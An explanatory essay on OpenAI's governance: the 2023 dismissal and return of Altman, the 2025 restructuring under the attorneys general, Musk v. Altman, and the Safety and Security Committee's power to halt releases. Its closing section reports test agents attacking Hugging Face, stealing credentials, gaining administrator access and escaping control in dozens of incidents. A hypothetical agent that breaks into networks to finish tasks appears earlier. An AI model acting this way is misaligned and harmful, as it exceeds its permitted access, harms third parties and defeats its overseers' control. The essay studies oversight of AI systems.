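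Sutskever confirmed that the directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. He said he was "not excited" about the idea.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reports. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also publicly offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who left. He testified that he was trying to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would also have endangered Microsoft's investment. Murati's testimony makes the offer look less hostile than it did at the time. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, she feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, and planned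 to keep the company together partly by rallying them around partners such as Microsoft.

More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Press reports at the time put OpenAI's staff at about 770, so roughly 97% signed. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

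The sale of employee shares, which later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, was still pending. The company's collapse would have destroyed most of that value, and even a long dispute might have deterred the buyers.

On Tuesday, November 21, the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In March 2024 the new board gave Altman his seat back and added three directors with experience running large organisations.

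Legally, the nonprofit's board was in control throughout. Altman made this point in court, saying that the outgoing directors had fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors. But Musk's lawyer pressed him about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). The lawyer also played a 2024 podcast clip in which Altman said that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work" and called this a governance failure.

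### Did safety lose to profit?

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board's special committee hired in December 2023, attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the directors. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published, they concluded that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or the company's finances. Their review is the main evidence against the popular account, in which cautious directors tried to restrain a reckless company, and investors and staff with shares defeated them.

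The former directors mostly agree in their testimony about what led to the dismissal. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. So although the directors dismissed Altman hastily, the distrust behind their decision was long-standing.

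But some of the alleged dishonesty was about releases and safety. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board. Zilis is not an impartial witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account fits Toner's.

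Murati described a more direct evasion of a safety check. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". This is one witness's account of one conversation, and it concerns what Altman told her, not what he told the directors. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner made the broader charge that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

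Altman denies deceiving anyone, and testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer put other people's accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He also has a reasonable defence over ChatGPT. OpenAI had sold access to similar language models since 2020, and few people expected a chat window to matter so much, so managers might honestly have thought the launch didn't need the board's attention.

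WilmerHale's conclusion doesn't refute the directors' accounts. It rules out a dispute over whether a particular product was safe, but a board can't judge the safety of any product if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it. Directors who learn about a release from social media have no chance to decide whether it should happen.

The review also needs careful reading, because the committee that commissioned it belonged to a board formed in the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is a weak defence of him, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust even when it isn't obliged to. WilmerHale also accepted that the old board had the discretion to dismiss him and had stated its reasons accurately.

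The role of profit is harder to judge. Sutskever and Murati had both criticised Altman's honesty, but both said they supported his return because they feared for the company. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying that without Altman's return "the company would be destroyed". He may have wanted to protect the mission, his colleagues, his shares or all three.

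The popular account is therefore wrong about what triggered the firing but partly right about the result. The directors were trying to restore their oversight of a chief executive they didn't trust, and safety depended on that oversight. They lost to an investor and a staff who both had a lot of money at stake, though nobody can say how much the money influenced them.

### When a threat to quit works

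A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it can't stop the staff from leaving and taking most of the project's value with them. A small decision tree shows when the threat of a staff exodus should make the board give in. Suppose the directors score each outcome by how well it serves the mission.

| Outcome | Value to the mission |
| --- | --- |
| The board keeps the chief executive | 60 |
| It dismisses him and the staff stay | 80 |
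| It dismisses him, then takes him back | 40 |
| It dismisses him and the staff leave | 10 |

Taking him back scores less than keeping him because the directors who objected have to resign and their successors will be warier of him.

The board chooses twice. It decides whether to dismiss him and, if the staff threaten to leave, whether to stand firm. It should work out the later choice before making the earlier one. If *q* is the chance that the staff really would leave, standing firm is worth

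*80 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 80 − 70q.*

Taking him back is worth 40, so the board should do it if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Never dismissing him is worth 60, so dismissing him makes sense only if *q* is below 2/7, or about 29%. If *q* is between 29% and 57%, dismissing him is a mistake, but a board that has already done so should not take him back.

Directors who put the chance of a walkout at 10% would dismiss the chief executive, since dismissing him would be worth 73. If a letter from the staff then raised their estimate to 90%, refusing to reinstate him would be worth only 17, and they would take him back. OpenAI's directors may have reasoned roughly this way. WilmerHale found that they hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, and Sutskever changed sides once he thought it would destroy the company. Directors who foresee a walkout won't dismiss the chief executive,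 so a chief executive with a loyal staff can have real control over the board even if nobody makes a threat.

The chance of a walkout depends on what each employee expects the others to do. An engineer might hold shares that will be worth $1.5 million if the company carries on under a new chief executive, but only $200,000 if most of her colleagues leave. Another company offers her the same salary and shares worth $1 million. If she puts the chance of a mass departure at *p*, staying is worth 1.5 − 1.3*p* million dollars on average. She leaves if *p* is above 38%, because staying is then worth less than $1 million. The table shows how this threshold changes with her circumstances.

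| Situation | Value of staying if colleagues stay | Value of leaving | She leaves if the chance of a mass departure is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has to find a new job alone | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | 92% |
| A rival offers everyone a job | $1.5 million | $1 million | 38% |
| A rival offers jobs and the dismissal halts a share sale | $1.1 million | $1 million | 11% |
| A rival offers jobs but the board persuades her it was right | $1.5 million | $0.6 million | 69% |

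In the last row, the engineer would give up $400,000 to avoid following a chief executive who she now believes misled the board.

A rival's offer makes the threat far more credible, and a public letter strengthens it further by raising *p*. Even an engineer without another job may conclude that staying is worse than leaving once nearly all her colleagues have signed. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and nobody knows how many of OpenAI's staff would have left. But if enough of them believed that the others would leave, each would have had a reason to leave too.

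Staff equity can weaken or strengthen the threat of a mass departure. If the engineer's shares would be worth $3 million under a new chief executive, she would join the rival only if the chance of a mass departure was above 71%, because she would have more to lose by leaving. Equity strengthens the threat when employees think the value of their shares depends on the person the board has just dismissed. The board can remove part of that fear if it can quickly assure them that a share sale will go ahead.

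The rival's offer also changes what the board loses in a walkout. If a walkout would scatter the staff and slow the work, a director who thought the work dangerous might score that outcome at 50 instead of 10, and standing firm would always be better than taking the chief executive back. But Microsoft had the computers and the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, so much of the same work could have continued there, outside the nonprofit's control, and letting OpenAI fail would have done little for safety.

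### This board or any board

OpenAI's directors made several mistakes that another board could avoid. According to WilmerHale, they gave Altman no opportunity to answer their concerns and didn't warn the people whose support they would need. Nadella testified that he never received a clear explanation, and he called the episode "amateur city". The directors chose an interim chief executive who didn't want Altman removed. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and at first didn't know about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff.

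The directors also had a stronger case than they made in public. Toner testified that much of the board's evidence came from Murati and Sutskever, the company's two most senior technical leaders. If both had publicly supported the board on Friday and given examples, fewer employees might have signed the letter. The board had reasons for secrecy, since a warning would have given Altman time to organise his supporters and details might have exposed the people who had complained. But secrecy was useful only until the announcement, and the directors still said little afterwards.

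Better preparation wouldn't have removed the company's dependence on its staff and on Microsoft's computers, which would have left any board vulnerable.

Ordinary company boards also risk losing staff when they dismiss a popular chief executive, but they usually do it to make the company more valuable, so they can expect some support from investors and from employees with shares. A nonprofit board that enforces a mission at the expense of profit asks both groups to accept a loss. This is a weakness of the nonprofit form, at least when the company depends on outside capital and pays its staff in shares.

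The events of November 2023 only partly tested that weakness, because the directors weren't asking anyone to give up a profitable product. A new chief executive might have earned just as much for investors. The board still failed, which is discouraging because investors could oppose it more strongly if it blocked a lucrative model.

Stopping one release is nevertheless a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. The staff would keep their leader and their jobs, and the directors could point to a failed test instead of a general loss of trust. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior will intervene only when the stakes outweigh the harm of intervening, so a board can use a less disruptive power more often. OpenAI's nonprofit has had an explicit power to halt a release since 2025, but the directors can use it only if they hear about the release beforehand.

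## How the law can hold a company to a charitable mission

Even if OpenAI's directors hear about a dangerous release beforehand, they might still allow it because it will make money. That would breach their duty to the mission, but the duty has little force unless someone can sue them over it. A nonprofit has no shareholders to do this, so the law lets a short list of other people sue instead.

### Who can sue

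A nonprofit's directors can usually sue a colleague who misuses its money, and some states let a single dissenting director sue the rest. These lawsuits don't help if no director objects, or if the dissenters have left the board, as most of the directors who dismissed Altman did.

The state attorney general can ask a court to make a charity's directors, even the entire board, follow its purpose, repay money or leave. OpenAI is supervised by two attorneys general because it incorporated in Delaware and registered as a charity in California (OpenAI, 2017). According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She is elected only in Delaware, whose roughly one million residents make up about one in 8,000 of those beneficiaries.

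Donors can rarely sue a charity over how it uses their money, because a completed gift belongs to the charity. Someone who gave a hospital $1 million on the written condition that it keep its children's ward open may have a claim if the ward closes, but someone who gave because they admired the hospital usually doesn't.

Members of the public can hardly ever sue. Courts sometimes make an exception for a small group with a special interest, such as the residents of a charitable old people's home, but a person whose only interest is as a member of humanity shares that interest with everyone else. If everyone could sue, a charity might spend its money on lawyers, and rivals could use the courts to harass it. But under this rule, when the attorney general is busy, timid or friendly with the board, often nobody else can act.

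An attorney general who does sue may lose, because courts defer to directors. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors decided properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. Suppose a board reads a test report, hears two experts disagree about a model's risk and votes to release the model. A judge who would have voted the other way will still let the decision stand. The rule is sensible, since few people would join a board if every honest mistake led to a lawsuit. But OpenAI's mission is so broad that directors could defend almost any release they sincerely believed served it. The law works much better against directors who took money or ignored a warning.

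In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to make a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against the public benefit, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). An attorney general's power over charities extends to such a company only through a charity that controls it. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, former OpenAI employees and others, pointed out to both attorneys general that they would have too little authority over the company if the nonprofit's board did.

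### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 agreements

OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have put the company largely beyond the reach of the attorneys general. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned shares but had no more control than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to convert because, according to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company became a more traditional business without profit caps.

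Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and later hired her own financial adviser. The Markup (2025) reported that by January 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was asking how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. Lawfare argued that OpenAI's plans depended on how the two attorneys general interpreted its articles of incorporation.

The campaign's open letter to them in April, Not For Private Gain (2025), argued that OpenAI was trying to build AGI, but that its charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. If that is right, even a fair price for the nonprofit's control wouldn't have been enough, because spending the money on clinics would not let the nonprofit stop an unsafe release.

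A separate coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, Eyes on OpenAI, wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to an independent charity. According to LAist, their precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer whose conversion to a for-profit business in the 1990s endowed two large health foundations. An independent charity would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but it couldn't have halted a model. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused a similar group of petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

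On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Their pressure probably explains most of the decision because, unlike the campaigners, they had the power to go to court, though the letters may have made it easier for the attorneys general to press OpenAI.

In May, Rose Chan Loui, a scholar of nonprofit law, thought there was something to celebrate but asked what would back up the promise of control. A nonprofit can be "in control" of a company because it has the right to run it, or merely because it has the right to elect its board. Chan Loui had earlier studied OpenAI with Jill Horwitz and Ellen Aprill as a test of how far a charity's board can control its subsidiaries.

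In September, Taylor (2025), the chair of both boards, promised the nonprofit a stake worth over $100 billion and a charter under which the mission would always guide safety decisions (*Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject the plan, arguing that the whole enterprise had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October, on conditions.

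### The terms

California's conditions are in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between Attorney General Bonta and the nonprofit. Delaware's conditions, most of which match California's, are in a statement of no objection.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares called Class N. While it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell important assets or create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation can therefore choose the whole board while owning only 26% of the company.

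Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation allows this by a two-thirds vote, but limits removals to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares. If new share sales cut its stake to 15%, the others would need only 78%. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements, so investors couldn't take control of the board this way, but they could threaten to remove a director who seemed too cautious. The Foundation's own board may also decide to give up its Class N shares.

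On safety and security, both agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director could still vote for a release because the model would help to cure diseases, since that benefits humanity, but not because it would bring in $5 billion. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so on its natural reading the clause also stops directors from counting the gain in the Foundation's shares. On paper, this addresses the worry that the Foundation's charitable plans would give it a motive to release models, though a determined director could argue that funding medical research is itself the mission.

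The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives whatever its directors regularly receive. By October 2026, a second Foundation director also had to have no seat on the company's board.

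The remaining terms are meant to keep the attorneys general informed. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights, and it must pay for any experts Bonta hires to review the proposal. Members of one of the Foundation's board committees must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None of these terms gives either attorney general a veto, so if Bonta opposed a change of control, he would have to persuade the Foundation to drop it or go to court during the notice period.

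The memorandum has legal force. Both sides accepted the jurisdiction of San Francisco's Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, so he could reopen the matter if OpenAI hid something important. But the memorandum sets no fine for breaking a promise, and the parties to it are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation. If the company did not comply, the attorney general's clearest course would be to sue the Foundation for failing to make it do so.

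Some of the promises are also weaker than they look. California requires the company only to publish the Charter, which contains the promise to stop competing with a safer rival that is close to AGI. The Delaware summary refers to the company "using" the Charter's principles, which is stronger, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but says the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

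### What the nonprofit gave up

The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the structure before 2025, the plan OpenAI dropped and the result.

| | Until October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | Votes as a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt releases |
| If profit and mission conflict | Mission comes first | Directors balance them | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise balance |
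| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity (2023 reports) and all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

Before the exchange, the nonprofit's own stake was small, and its valuable right was to the profit above the caps. People often say the nonprofit traded full ownership for 26%, which is therefore misleading about money, though roughly right about control.

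Whether 26% is a good price depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. OpenAI hasn't published its final caps, so this example assumes that they would have limited everyone's ordinary returns to $2 trillion in total, with 2% of that and everything above it going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI pays out $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit gets $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If it pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets about $8 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The nonprofit is therefore better off under the new terms unless OpenAI pays out more than about $2.65 trillion. The caps were meant for that case, in which AGI earns more than any business in history.

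The warrant may offset part of this loss. OpenAI describes it as a right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but has not said how many shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. That seems a little overstated if the warrant depends on the share price in 2040, since a two-month delay now would hardly affect that price. But the warrant does reward the Foundation for growth, and an agreement to slow the whole industry might well prevent a tenfold rise.

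Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialise AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, those rights now also cover AGI. The paper calls the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss".

### Was it a good deal?

OpenAI calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Jennings said that it "requires primacy for safety and security". She and Bonta both promised to watch the company, and she said her office was willing to go to court.

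Not For Private Gain's verdict is more mixed, and more useful because the campaign had opposed restructuring altogether. It concluded that the restructuring plainly didn't advance the mission but was a substantial improvement on the original proposal. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's lawyers, credits the attorneys general with winning major concessions compared with the "flagrant misappropriation" he says OpenAI first proposed.

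Harsher critics doubt that formal control means much. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He goes too far, since the nonprofit's board once dismissed the chief executive, and Kolter has since testified that his committee formally asked for two models to be delayed. But that dismissal failed, which is a good reason to expect trouble in a serious dispute.

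Fortune (2026) writes that the Foundation "ceded 74% control", which confuses its share of the profits with its power to choose directors. The article also quotes the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who sees the changes as a signal that OpenAI puts profit above the safety of its products. The agreements require directors to put safety above profit when they make safety decisions. Ebrahim's reading is more plausible for the company's other decisions, such as lobbying against a safety law, where directors may now weigh profit against the mission.

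The overlap between the two boards is the most serious weakness. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation had to decide whether to remove the company's directors for approving a launch, nearly everyone voting would be judging their own decision. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told LAist that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

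OpenAI defends having shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Shared directors know the business, and a separate board could easily end up poorly informed and dependent on managers. A better compromise might have been to keep some shared directors but give outside directors their own staff and a majority on the Foundation's board.

The attorneys general probably got most of what they could at the time. Their bargaining position was strongest before the deal closed, when OpenAI needed them not to object and each month of delay was expensive. Now they have to find and prove a breach. Bonta also had other things to bargain for. The memorandum's first promise is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, and its opening pages discuss jobs and tax revenue at length. An official who wants a company to stay in his state has a reason to hesitate before suing it, though that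 doesn't mean Bonta traded safety for jobs.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its mission as a donor. OpenAI's *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) lists his main claims as breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. He alleged that he gave money for a charitable purpose, that OpenAI's leaders misled him about it, and that they unfairly kept the benefits when they turned to making money. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* describes his theory as a breach of duties to "donors like him".

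Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, to unwind the 2025 restructuring. He also sought a payment to OpenAI's nonprofit, rather than to himself, which press accounts put at between "more than $100 billion", in Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, and $150 billion. The attorneys general's approval didn't block his case, because the memorandum doesn't affect other lawsuits. His lawyer said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct".

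OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), it argued that Musk knew this and sued because he couldn't have sole control. He had proposed taking control of OpenAI in 2018, and he founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. Strict rules about who can sue are meant to keep out competitors like Musk, but few people without a competitor's money could have paid for a three-week trial that put OpenAI's directors under oath.

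Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case into a liability phase and a possible remedies phase. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in 2024, which put the cut-off dates at August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Any harm he suffered had to come after those dates, but the jury found that it came before. Musk said he hadn't understood the full change at OpenAI until 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so close to its early decisions should have known much sooner.

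The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable obligations, because the verdict form covered only the time limits for suing (The Decoder, 2026). Neither Musk's supporters nor OpenAI can fairly cite the verdict as evidence of whether it did. Time limits are a particular problem when a charity changes gradually. A donor who had sued in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm, would have heard that the nonprofit was still in control and nothing was lost. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring this kind of case, which is another reason public enforcement matters more than donors' lawsuits.

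Musk announced that he would take the case to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, and Bloomberg Law described it as heading there, but his announcement does not show that he has filed an appeal. The appeal that International Business Times reported that summer is in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. Even if Musk appeals and wins on the time limits, the case would most likely return to the trial court, so a ruling on the merits would still be a long way off.

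### A risky release that directors call commercial

The agreements are hardest to apply when directors deny that a decision concerns safety. Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new coding agent sometimes breaks into other companies' networks to finish a task. Engineers add a filter that prevents most of these break-ins. A rival is about to launch a similar agent, and waiting two months for a better filter would cost OpenAI $4 billion in sales. The directors record in their minutes that the filter has settled the safety issue and that the launch date is a commercial matter. Under the agreements, they may consider the $4 billion in lost sales only if the launch is not a safety decision.

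The directors can reasonably argue that if any remaining risk made the whole launch a safety matter, they could hardly ever consider money, because almost every AI product carries some risk. The attorneys general also wrote "safety and security issues" when they could have written "all releases". But this argument is much stronger for the price of a subscription than for an agent that still breaks into networks, because choosing to launch before the better filter is ready is a decision about how much risk to accept.

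A court might have trouble deciding what counts as "safety and security", and the public can't see how OpenAI decides. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the company hasn't said how it interprets the phrase, and that neither the SSC's contract nor the 2024 board resolution defining its authority is public. The attorneys general are better placed to find out, since the memorandum entitles California to a copy of the contract.

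The SSC could object most quickly. The mission-only duty expressly covers the committee's own decisions, so once the committee takes up the launch, the company's directors can't avoid the duty by calling the matter commercial. The committee could order a halt, and if the company refused, the Foundation could dismiss the company's directors or ask a court to enforce the contract. But the committee would have to know about the break-ins. Kolter would see the launch papers if they went to the company's board, but he might see nothing if managers approved the launch themselves.

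If the committee knew and did nothing, an attorney general could sue. Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to declare the launch a safety matter and order the Foundation to treat it as one. He would have a better chance with this request than with an argument that the directors had misjudged the risk, because judges decide for themselves what an agreement means. He could also accuse the Foundation's directors of disloyalty and ask for their removal. The minutes would support that accusation, because a board that considered the $4 billion can't easily claim that it considered only the mission.

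Shareholders with enough stock could sue the company's directors too, but most of them would profit from the launch. The Foundation is the shareholder with the best reason to sue, but it is run by largely the same people as the company. A donor would have to show that their gift gave them a right to object, a question *Musk v. Altman* left undecided. The companies whose networks the agent might enter couldn't sue to enforce the mission, but they could complain to an attorney general. California's attorney general can authorise a private person to bring a case in the state's name but doesn't have to.

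Anyone who objected to a release would have very little time to stop it. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of changes to its structure, but not of releases, and the next quarterly meeting might be seven weeks away. If an employee or a committee member raises the alarm before the launch, a judge can issue a temporary order within days. Otherwise Bonta would probably first hear about the agent from people it had harmed. A court could then order OpenAI to withdraw it and might make the directors pay damages, but in a case about the charity's purpose that money would go to the Foundation. A hospital whose network the agent had broken into would have to sue separately for its own losses.

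## The nonprofit's power to stop a release, as used so far

The nonprofit's best chance of stopping a dangerous launch is the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because it can act before the launch, while a court usually hears about one afterward. When OpenAI formed the committee in 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By February 2025, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). In October 2025, the agreements with the attorneys general made this power a condition of the restructuring and kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board.

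### From staff tests to launch

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. Four groups help decide whether it advances.

| Who | What they do | What they can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Test the model and its safeguards | They can advise stopping a test |
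| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards | Nothing without management's approval |
| Management | Approves or rejects the recommendations | Any test, training run or release |
| SSC | Oversees management's decisions | A release, even one that the company's thresholds permit |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company, and that management may reject the group's advice. Suppose testers find that a new model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. The group recommends a two-month delay to build a better filter, but management overrules it and plans to launch on Friday. The SSC could still halt the launch, but only if someone tells it before Friday, and everyone who has handled the matter so far works under Altman.

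According to OpenAI, the committee oversees major releases, and in 2024 it reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an early reasoning model. Its role in smaller decisions is less clear. In the November post, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" is sensible, because a company that trains many models makes too many safety decisions for a few directors to look at each one. But outsiders can't tell which decisions reach the committee, or whether management has to report the recommendations it rejects.

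### Two delays that nobody resisted

Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman* is the only direct evidence that the committee has used its power. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's September review of the restructuring. He added that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which had delayed other models. He also said nobody had pushed back.

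Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a description of the committee's powers on a website. He was under oath, and managers must have sent at least some models to the committee before launch, or it couldn't have delayed them. But he was describing his own committee's work, at a trial where OpenAI had to defend its treatment of its mission. The public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted, and they may have come before October 2025. Not For Private Gain counts his testimony as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the agreements' term on halting releases, which seems slightly generous since the delays are undated.

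Nobody objected to these delays, so they don't show that the committee can enforce anything. Managers may have agreed that the models weren't ready, or the committee may have asked only for delays it expected them to accept. Managers may also have disliked the delays but known the committee would insist, and they may now hold back weak candidates without being asked. In that case the committee is very powerful, though its record would look almost the same as a timid committee's.

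Kolter's testimony is weak evidence of whether the SSC is strong (it would stand firm against management) or weak (it would give way). Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Suppose also that a strong committee has a 60% chance of ending up with a record like the one Kolter described, and a weak one has a 70% chance because it avoids requests that would start a fight. The observer should then lower the chance of a strong committee from 50% to 46%. The evidence would be much stronger if the committee had blocked a profitable model for six months over Altman's objections. If a strong committee had a 10% chance of leaving that record and a weak one had a 1% chance, the same observer should be 91% sure that the committee was strong.

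These numbers are invented. A conflict between the board and managers would give better evidence, but nobody should wish for one, because a company whose managers accept safety delays without argument is better than one whose board has to overrule them. Still, the legal powers of OpenAI's previous board were also undisputed until it used them against someone who resisted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

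In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to Not For Private Gain, they ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they accessed five customer datasets, although Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing products. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

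The SSC's power to halt a release didn't apply because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. The committee's contractual approval right might well cover testing a dangerous model, but that depends on wording OpenAI hasn't published.

According to the public record, staff made the decisions that mattered. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and on July 7 the company resumed its cyber tests. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures. If nobody had, the committee had no chance to intervene; otherwise, it let the tests continue, which is more defensible in June than after the server crashed. OpenAI later said that the SSC would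 oversee its investigation, which is the committee's only known role in these events.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company. He alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to Xinhua, the complaint also states that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

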